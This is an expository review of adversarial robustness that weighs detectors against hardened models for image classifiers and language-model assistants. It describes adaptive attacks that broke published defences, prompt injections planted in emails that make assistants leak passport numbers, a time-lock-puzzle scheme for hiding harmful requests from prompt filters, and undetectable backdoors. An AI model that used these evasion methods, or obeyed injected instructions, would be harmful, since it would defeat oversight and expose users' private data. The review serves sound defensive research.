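Weak tests are not a concern for defences with mathematical proofs, and their results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a limit of 4/255, and the best proven detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less here, because extra computing time clearly helps with proofs. In principle, a computer could certify any classifier by checking every picture within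 the limit.

### What slowness and the factor of two are worth

The classifier in the theorem is slow because it has to search through so many pictures. With changes of up to 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine settings, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. So the theorem allows a good detector to exist even where no fast classifier is equally good. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of computation, and the theorem doesn't rule out an easy detector for those tasks.

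Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising from limited data. The conversion needs no more data than the detector did, and it uses unlimited computation only to classify inputs, which should help less than using it in training. This argument about image classifiers is reasonable, but it is not part of the proof.

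Even if detection has no advantage beyond the one the theorem describes, it still tolerates changes twice as large. On CIFAR-10, the best classifiers without a reject option reached about 67% robust accuracy at 8/255 at the time. The 79% achieved at 4/255 implies that a slow detector could reach 79% at 8/255, about 12 percentage points higher.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried to achieve this gain with a fast, approximate version of the converse. A small adversarially trained network had 44.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, and rejection raised it to 63.4%. When the system also trained on the batch of unlabelled test pictures, it reached 73.9% with rejection, below the 79% that the theorem makes plausible, and 51.6% without it. The gain from rejection alone is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 45.8% for what it describes as the same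 rejecting network under the same kind of attack. In all these figures, a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, even though the user gets no answer.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Sticker attacks are usually measured by the size of the connected patch the sticker covers, which doesn't obey it. If one sticker changes the top left corner of a road sign and another changes the bottom right, the combined change doesn't fit within one sticker of twice the size. The step from *x* to *x̂* to *x′* then fails, so the theorem doesn't show whether stickers are easier to detect than to withstand.

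### Inputs that come from anywhere

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner that may abstain can handle arbitrary inputs, which no learner that must always answer can do. Tramèr showed that a reject option hardly helps, but he counted errors differently, so the contradiction between the two results is only apparent.

In Tramèr's setting the attacker starts from a normal picture, and the right answer is always that picture's label, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker submit anything, and the right answer is the true label of whatever is submitted. Suppose someone sends the Korean skin classifier a photograph of contact dermatitis, which isn't a slightly altered photograph of hives, shingles or cellulitis. A detector can reject it, but the conversion from detector to classifier would search nearby for a photograph that the detector accepts. It may find none, and the label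 of any it finds will be wrong, so detection is easier than classification for inputs like this.

The two guarantees also differ for small changes. Tramèr's measure counts a picture as a failure if even one altered version within ε is misclassified without being detected, so a detector that misses one such version of every picture scores zero. Goldwasser and colleagues limit only the share of errors in a batch, where inputs that the detector would miss individually may be detectable as a group.

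That guarantee requires a simple class of rules. When Palumbo and colleagues applied a version of the algorithm to a deep network and attacked it with small changes designed to defeat it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%. That was the best result across settings, and it came from one at which the system rejected almost nothing. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues therefore shows what abstention can do in principle, but Tramèr's is the better guide to defending today's image classifiers against small changes.

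Sometimes detection and classification fail together. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give an artificial example in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. Each input contains a visible bit (0 or 1) and an encrypted bit, which is the correct label. In normal inputs the two match, so a classifier can learn to copy the visible one. An attacker who knows only the public encryption key can replace the visible bit with a random one. Nobody without the secret key can then efficiently work out the correct label or tell whether the two bits still match.

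### Detectors around a language model

Tramèr's theorem doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because it halves ε, the maximum size of the perturbation, and text has no natural equivalent. Also, an image classifier that detects tampering must still recover the original label to resist the attack, whereas a chatbot that detects a request for a nerve agent recipe only has to refuse. Prompt injection is more like the image case. A model that detects a hidden instruction in a web page can safely stop, but to resist the attack it must ignore the instruction and finish the user's task.

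A chatbot's detector can also judge the topic of a conversation, check the reply and, like Anthropic's probe, read the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that text-only filters miss the evidence in activations, and that a filter on replies acts only after an attack has affected the model.

None of this guarantees that detection is possible. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast filter on prompts can work. They make four assumptions:

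- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's makers could send the model test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's weights.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the maker picks two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* with a random number *r*. The solver has to square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *t* times. As far as anyone knows, a solver without *p* and *q* can't skip steps or share them among several computers. The maker can take a shortcut by dividing 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and raising *r* to the power of the remainder.

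For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, takes the remainder, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large for the solver to find, and even when *t* is a billion, the maker needs only a modest number of steps.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request can be disguised as random digits. A language model chooses randomly among likely words when it writes, so the attacker can use these digits in place of the random choices to generate a harmless-looking prompt. If "quick" and "fast" were equally likely, "quick" could stand for 0 and "fast" for 1. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle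 can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

A filter that rewrites prompts before passing them on might scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues extended the result to such filters, but only for edits that a sufficiently durable hidden watermark would survive.

The proof counts a filter as "much faster" than the model if it can take at most *t*^*c* steps when the model can take *t*, where *c* is a number below 1 that depends on the puzzle. If *t* is a trillion and *c* is 0.9, the filter gets about 63 billion steps, or 6% of the model's. In practice most filters are much smaller than the models they guard, so the assumption is realistic.

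Filtering replies needs a separate theorem, because a filter that checks replies has more information to use. Ball and colleagues showed that a model can produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This result covers only harm that is very hard to recognise, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that a filter on replies is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

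### What the theorem on filters leaves open

In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs about as much computation as the model itself, and access to the model's internals. The theorem supports this if a filter must work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. The model in the proof has a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever they contain, and developers have good reason not to build such a model. Ball and colleagues reply that real models have also shown unexpected behaviour, and that any user could trigger the mode in the proof without sharing a secret with the model.

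The theorem also doesn't cover a detector that reads activations. The model has to decrypt the hidden request to obey it, so the activations should contain some trace of the request at that point. A probe could look for this trace without solving the puzzle again. But nobody has proved that a probe that uses little compute would find it, and the model could represent the request in a form that the probe wasn't trained on.

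The theorem implies that the judgement about harm may have to come from something as capable as the model, and the model itself is an obvious candidate. But the theorem doesn't show that hardening works better, and Ball and colleagues describe follow-up work in which prompts inspired by their puzzles got past the built-in safety training of leading chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for similar limits in practice. Giving the filter more computation lowered the estimated rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested, including filters with access to the model's internals. This fits the theory, but the plateau could also mean that the filters tested were poor.

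It is sometimes possible to resist an attack without being able to detect it. An attacker who trains a model for someone else can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model will reveal. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) showed how to remove the effect of such backdoors without finding them, for some simple kinds of prediction. For example, if the right answers follow a linear rule *f*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. The user can choose *r* at random and ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, so the model never receives the *x* that the attacker prepared. Nobody knows a comparable identity for photographs or conversations.

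Gluch and colleagues found another such case among tasks with many valid answers. Each question in their task is a point in a long step-by-step calculation, and a correct answer has to carry the calculation further. Encryption hides how far along each question is. If developers fix a model in advance and limit how much it can compute, an attacker can feed its answers back as new questions until it fails. A fixed rule for flagging questions doesn't help, because the hard ones look like the easy ones. A defender who computes after seeing the question can continue the calculation from there. Gluch and colleagues present this as formal support for the finding that longer reasoning can make models more robust. But their defender does the calculation without the trained model, so the proof doesn't show that a chatbot gains the same protection by thinking for longer.

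## What adaptive attackers do to detectors and to hardened models

Researchers test published defences by trying to break them, knowing exactly how they work. These tests show how well existing defences hold up, which theorems don't. Giving the attacker this knowledge is fair for both detectors and hardened models, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once an attacker learns or guesses the design.

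### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers on handwritten digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They tried an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew only its design and training method.

The detectors had done well against simple, fast attacks. One detector, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of these. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that will produce a chosen wrong label. This attack was not designed to evade the detector, but the best version of the detector they could train caught only 81% of the altered pictures and also flagged 28% of the ordinary ones. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against this attack than their makers had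 expected.

When the detector is a neural network, an attacker who knows the detector can attack it and the classifier as one combined network. On handwritten digits, this worked every time against two detectors that had caught at least 98% of attacks made without knowledge of them. The attacker had to change the images only about 10% more than for an undefended classifier.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and flagged any picture whose answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because the detector caught 60% of the altered pictures. They then changed what the attack optimized for, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the new attack needed changes five times as large as before, but a person still couldn't see them.

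Keeping a detector secret hardly helped. The attacker trained a copy of one detector on separate data and designed pictures to fool the copy, and 98% of them also fooled the original. This took changes only 4% larger than the same method needed without a detector.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the test data that had little to do with the attack. One, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used patterns that were common in altered images of digits and almost absent from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the images' borders, which are nearly always blank in the original data but were faintly marked by existing attacks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the detector could not distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones. On digits, an attacker could evade it by avoiding changes that produced those patterns.

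### Nine defences in 2018

Most of the next group of defences were meant to make the classifier give the right answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defences resisted an attacker with full access to the network.

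Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows how much the classifier's loss would rise if each colour value rose slightly. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient less useful to the attacker. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value to one decimal place, raising a value from 0.62 to 0.63 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier still makes the same mistakes on other nearby pictures. Athalye and colleagues recovered a useful gradient by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when they computed it. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

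These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The table shows four of the defeated defences and the two that did not rely on a spoiled gradient. The limits on the attacker differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
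| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Coarse coding of colours, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47% |
| Adversarial training with attacks on an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

Only the two adversarially trained models did about as well as claimed, and an attacker could still fool the better one on more than half of the images. The colour-coding defence failed even though it was combined with adversarial training. It had been trained against a weak attack, and it was less robust than a network with adversarial training alone.

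Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence only makes errors harder to find without removing them. One sign is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the picture. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed, and any failure means it is missing errors that exist.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

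By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences tested them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. The developers of twelve confirmed the results. The table gives eight results on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was about 2.5/255 in the second row and 8/255 or very close to it in the others.

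| Defence | Original result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network designed to scramble the gradient, plus adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Group of networks trained to differ | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Group of networks with an error-correcting code | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Blending the input with other pictures, plus adversarial training | 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
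| Masking and rebuilding the picture, plus adversarial training | about 50% accuracy | 32% |
| Detector that tests the effect of random noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Adversarially trained detectors beside an ordinary classifier | 30% accuracy | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors that also choose the label | 55% accuracy | 37% |

Many of the original tests reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and others stopped the attack too soon. The tests of the group of differing networks included three very similar attacks that took only ten steps each. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of attack brought it to zero.

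Even careful developers could choose the wrong goal when attacking their own defense. The adversarially trained detectors in the last two rows include one detector for each label, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the developers "seemed to have done everything right". But when the developers attacked the version with a separate classifier, they tried to raise the scores of the detectors for every wrong label. They only needed to fool the detector for the label that the classifier had chosen, so they wasted part of the permitted change to the input.

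Most of the accuracy that remained came from adversarial training. The blending defence kept 43.9% accuracy, but the network inside it scored 42.5% without blending. The masking defence scored 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%. The detectors that kept some accuracy were also adversarially trained. The image tests therefore support only adversarial training, and only at the modest level of protection originally claimed for it. They don't show that hardening in general beats detection, since most hardening methods failed as badly as the detectors did.

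Tramèr and colleagues also warn that no automatic test can replace an attack designed for each defence. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr's team broke completely. The leaderboard's figures are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Adaptive attacks also work against defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 of them, including both filters and specially trained models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

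Google has compared the two approaches on its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that can read and write a user's emails and calendar entries. The attacker plants instructions in an email or meeting invitation, and succeeds if the assistant passes on private information such as the user's passport number. The researchers used invented conversations to develop attacks with three automated methods, then measured each attack on 500 new ones. With no defence, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting. An effective attack could cost less than $10 to develop.

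Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, four that changed the prompt and four that were detectors. The table shows how often the best of the three attackers obtained a passport number through a calendar entry. Without a defence, the best rate was 100%.

| Defence | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and examples of prompt injection | 67.6% | 98.4% |
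| Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Detector for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checking for an attack itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Detector that reads the untrusted text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Detector that reads the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

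Two of the detectors appear to do better when the attacker knows about them. This can't be a real advantage, because an informed attacker could still use the older attacks. The higher figure in each row is therefore the better guide to security. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the automated attackers a poor signal to learn from, much as the image defences of 2018 did.

By that measure, only the warning and the last detector worked well. The detector checks whether Gemini's response makes sense given the user's request. It isn't given the untrusted text, so an attacker can influence it only through what Gemini does. The warning was an instruction not to reveal private information, which would be a nuisance to a user who wanted to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues caution that both defences may suit this simple test, in which the attacker wants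 just one extra action, but work less well against longer attacks.

To harden Gemini 2.5, Google used its automated attackers to produce many successful injections, then trained the model on responses that ignored them and completed the user's task. Google produced these responses with the help of the warning and used the last detector in the table to remove any that still followed the attacker's instructions. It also applied reinforcement learning. The model's general abilities did not noticeably decline.

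Gemini 2.5 improved less on Gemini 2.0 when attackers could adapt to it. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5. When attackers practised on Gemini 2.5 itself, the best attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in an email test, which used tools from the training data. In a calendar test, which used tools left out of training, it fell only from 100% to 94.6%, though another attacker's rate fell from 98.6% to zero. Averaged over both tests and all three attackers, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points.

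In the calendar test, attackers succeeded 3.0% of the time against the best detector and 94.6% of the time against the hardened model. Google's results favour detection, whereas the tests on images favoured adversarial training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the detector protected the older model. Gemini 2.5, the hardened model, is more capable, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. A detector can also succeed just by stopping the assistant, while the hardened model was meant to finish the user's task.

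Adding the warning to the hardened model reduced the best attacker's success rate to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the older model with the warning. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers should combine it with other defences.

### What safeguards add to newer models

Anthropic has measured how much of its protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguards around it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Claude models operating a web browser, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

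| Model | Model only | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards stopped 5% to 22% of the attacks that would have fooled the model, and the improved ones stopped 80% to 86%. On these figures, better safeguards made more difference than a better model. Sonnet 4 with improved safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with none.

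An attacker's success depends heavily on the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

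If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, more than 99% of attackers would succeed within 25 tries. The actual success rate was much lower even after 200 tries, so some cases must be far harder to attack than others. Safeguards that leave a persistent attacker with a 57.1% success rate are a weak defence for an assistant that works on its own.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) found a similar effect across 21 test scenarios. An automated attacker's first message succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. The success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could see the responses and try again for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat the Claude model 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. Using three attacking models instead of one uncovered up to 2.4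 times as many different successful attacks, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to prompt injection showed the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent tests. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

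Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the model is immune. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The history of image defences is also a reason to wait for results from attacks designed specifically for this model.

### What an imperfect defence is worth

Defenders answer that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. Many attackers will reuse someone else's injection, and Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the injections developed against its predecessor. Shi and colleagues argue that combined defences force an attacker to use more skill and money, or to choose methods that are easier to notice. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, where every extra attempt also gives the company another chance to close the attacker's account.

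This argument is weaker for prompt injection, because the attacker may not need an account with the company and can send one message to many people. If an injection worked on 1.4% of the assistants that read it, an email read by a million assistants would succeed 14,000 times. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks like this, which take few resources and can be reused. The attacker can also practise on a private copy of the assistant, and may make thousands of attempts before sending the first message to a real user.

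Sceptics conclude that neither a detector nor a hardened model can guarantee safety. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Designers can still limit what a model is able to do when it is fooled.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats the language model as untrusted. It separates control flow (which actions the system takes, and in what order) from the data those actions handle. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

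Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to the calendar. The program has three steps:

1. Open the email.
2. Have the second model extract the date.
3. Create a calendar entry with that date.

If the email also contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled. But it can only return a value for the date, and the program has no step that sends anything. The protection doesn't depend on recognising the instruction or on training a model to ignore it, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

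Fixing the assistant's steps in advance doesn't always prevent an attack. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses where the report goes. CaMeL therefore checks each action against a security policy, which might allow the assistant to send a private file only to people who already have access to it. If an action breaks the policy, the system can ask the user to approve it, a form of abstention on a single action instead of the whole request.

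If the policies are right and the software has no faults, the guarantee covers what the system does, but not whether the data are true. The email's author can still give a false date or mislead a user who asked only for a summary. The design also doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful.

CaMeL also can't do some useful tasks. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the system can't write the whole program before it reads the email, because the email determines the actions. The same is true when an assistant has to read an error message or a web page to decide what to do next. Letting untrusted text determine the next step would make these tasks possible, but it would also give attackers back the control that the design takes away. Strict policies also interrupt users with requests for approval, and a user who receives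 many of them may begin to accept them without reading.

*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, lists several other designs that limit what a fooled model can do. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data by how much the system should trust it, and restrict what the system may do with each kind. Progent lets developers set rules for which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately from one another. Shi and colleagues see CaMeL as an addition to adversarial training, since a model that resists most injections will make fewer of the mistakes that CaMeL can't prevent, such as a false summary.

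## Whether anomaly flags work when nobody is attacking

Most unusual inputs have no attacker behind them. A hospital sends scans from a new machine, a camera lens gets dirty, or a user asks a question that has no answer. Nobody designed these inputs to evade a detector, so flagging them ought to be easier than flagging an attack. Detectors work well on inputs that look very different from the training data, but much less well on those that look only slightly different. A system in ordinary use probably receives more of the slightly different ones.

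### Three ways to score unusualness

A detector needs a number for how unusual an input is. The simplest is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a baseline for later methods to beat. If *z*ₖ is the raw score for label *k*, the softmax formula gives that label a probability of

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z* and Σ adds up the terms for all the labels. The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and flags the input if it is low. This costs nothing extra, because the classifier computes the probabilities anyway.

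Another kind of score measures distance from the training data. Engineers don't compare the pictures themselves, since two photographs of the same rash can differ in almost every colour value. They compare features, the numbers that the network computes just before its raw scores. For each class, they record the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature over the training examples. The distance of a new input from that class is then

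*D* = √( ((*f*₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((*f*₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … ),

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the input's features. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Suppose there are two features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the input differs from the class average by 4 on one and by 1 on the other. Each difference is two standard deviations, so *D* = √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. A fuller version, called the Mahalanobis distance, allows for features that tend to rise and fall together.

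Energy is a third score, computed from the raw scores before softmax turns them into percentages:

*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The energy is low if at least one label has a high raw score, so high energy is a sign of an unusual input. The two sets of raw scores in the earlier softmax example (4, 1 and 0, and −96, −99 and −100) have the same top probability, but their energies are −4.07 and 95.93, so an energy detector would rate the second input as far more unusual. The logarithm of the top probability equals the top raw score plus the energy, which is −0.07 in both cases. The overall level of the scores therefore affects energy but not confidence.

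### Very confident, and far from the data

Suppose a classifier judges growths by size alone, and its raw score for "malignant" minus its raw score for "benign" is a lead equal to the size in millimetres minus 5. Its confidence in "malignant" is then 1/(1 + exp(−lead)), which is 73% for a growth of 6 mm and 98% for one of 9 mm. For a reading of 50 mm it is above 99.99999%, even if no growth in the training data was larger than 9 mm and the reading is a measurement error. Training set the boundary between the labels at 5 mm, and the classifier's confidence rises with distance from that boundary, even at sizes where it had no training examples.

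Large networks can behave in the same way. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that in networks that use ReLU, the most common type of unit, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the confidence towards 100%. These networks consist of many linear pieces. Once an input is far enough out, scaling it up further keeps it within the same piece, where one label's score pulls further ahead of the others. Colour values have a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled up indefinitely, but the digit classifier's high confidence on random noise shows that the problem can occur within that limit.

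Energy has the same weakness here. The raw score for "malignant" keeps rising with size, so the energy keeps falling and the 50 mm reading looks more and more normal. The distance score does better because 50 mm is far from both class averages.

### Unusual inputs that look familiar

Distance depends on what the features record. Training a network to tell hives, shingles and cellulitis apart doesn't require it to learn what separates hives from contact dermatitis. The network may therefore give a photograph of contact dermatitis nearly the same features as a typical case of hives, in which case the confidence, distance and energy scores will all look ordinary.

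Hendrycks and Gimpel's results with the confidence score show how much the kind of unusual input matters.

| Training data | Unusual inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| Small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
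| Messages on 15 newsgroup topics | Messages on 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

Blog posts are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are. The grammar tagger was more confident on them, and the detector was not much better than guessing. These networks are old and simple, and newer ones would do better, but no score can completely separate two sources if some inputs could have come from either. This overlap is often harmless, since the tagger can probably handle a blog sentence that could have appeared in a newspaper. The dangerous inputs look ordinary to the network but have a different right answer, as the dermatitis does.

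### Slides from another hospital

An input can also be unusual without being hard to classify. If a new hospital stains its tissue slides a different colour, a sensitive detector may flag every slide from that hospital, including the many that the classifier would read correctly. These flags are useful to the engineers, but they don't help decide which slides a person should read. For that, the system has to rank the slides by how likely the classifier is to misread them.

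Rabanser tested whether confidence still gives a useful ranking after this kind of change. One test used CIFAR-10C, which contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that software has damaged at five levels of severity. Another used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection task in which the test slides come from a different hospital system than the training slides. A third used two interlocking crescents of artificial data points, which Rabanser sheared, rotated or moved after training.

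In each case, Rabanser plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, and compared the result with the best possible curve. If a classifier with overall accuracy *a* abstained on its errors before anything else, it would be 100% accurate until coverage exceeded *a*, and its accuracy would then be *a* divided by the coverage. As the shift grew, the real curve fell further below this ideal. Abstaining no longer left the classifier with the easy inputs, and Rabanser describes such systems as "over-confidently wrong".

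An invented example shows how bad this could get. The classifier in the earlier example misread 80 of 1,000 scans, and 60 of those errors were among the 200 scans it was least confident about. Suppose it misreads 200 of 1,000 scans at a new hospital and again abstains on the 200 it is least confident about.

| Hospital and ranking | Errors in 1,000 scans | Errors among the 200 least confident | Error rate on the other 800 |
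|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospital | 80 | 60 | 2.5% |
| New hospital, ranking still catches three quarters of errors | 200 | 150 | 6.3% |
| New hospital, random ranking | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| New hospital, misleading ranking | 200 | 20 | 22.5% |

In the last row, 180 of the 800 answers are wrong, an error rate of 22.5%. The classifier's error rate would have been 20% if it had answered everything, so the staff would read 200 extra scans and the remaining answers would be less reliable than with no flagging.

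Rabanser's experiments show that abstention leaves many more errors behind after a shift, but they don't show that real rankings get as bad as that. The wider gap between the two curves could come from a worse ranking or simply from a classifier that makes more errors, since it then has more to misplace. With a completely random ranking, for example, the area between the curves is −*a* ln *a* for a classifier with accuracy *a*, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%.

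A hospital would also have set its threshold on familiar scans. If the classifier stays confident on new scans, it will abstain about as often as before, so staff won't notice the problem from the number of abstentions.

The strongest ranking method in Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), the published version of this work, was an ensemble, which trains five copies of the network from different starting points and averages their answers. In the thesis, a small network on CIFAR-100 had a gap of 0.086 with ordinary confidence and 0.065 with an ensemble. Recalibrating the confidence cut the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but hardly changed the gap (0.085). A much larger network reduced the gap to 0.031, even with ordinary confidence.

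The larger network's gap is smaller partly because it has fewer errors to rank. These figures all come from undamaged test pictures, so they don't show how well an ensemble would rank scans from a new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a system in use needs either a ranking that stays reliable when the inputs shift or a separate detector for the shift. Although their research is about how to abstain well, they also recommend training the classifier to be robust to such shifts.

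### Training on more varied data

It is easier to harden a network against natural changes than against attacks, because engineers can train it on a wider range of ordinary changes instead of searching for the worst possible one. The easiest way is augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and keeps the original labels. AugMix, a method that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, blends several altered versions of each picture. It reduced the error rate on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures from 28.4% to 12.4%.

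The augmented network achieves this improvement while classifying all 1,000 pictures. To match it by abstaining, a classifier that gets 284 of the 1,000 wrong would have to abstain on at least 183, even if it abstained only on pictures it would have gotten wrong.

Hardening has also worked on Camelyon17. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues reported in 2021 that a standard network correctly classified about 71% of images from the new hospital without augmentation and 82% with it. Accuracy reached 91% when the network first learned from unlabelled slides, including some from the new hospital. A developer may not have those in advance, but a hospital can usually supply some before it starts using the system.

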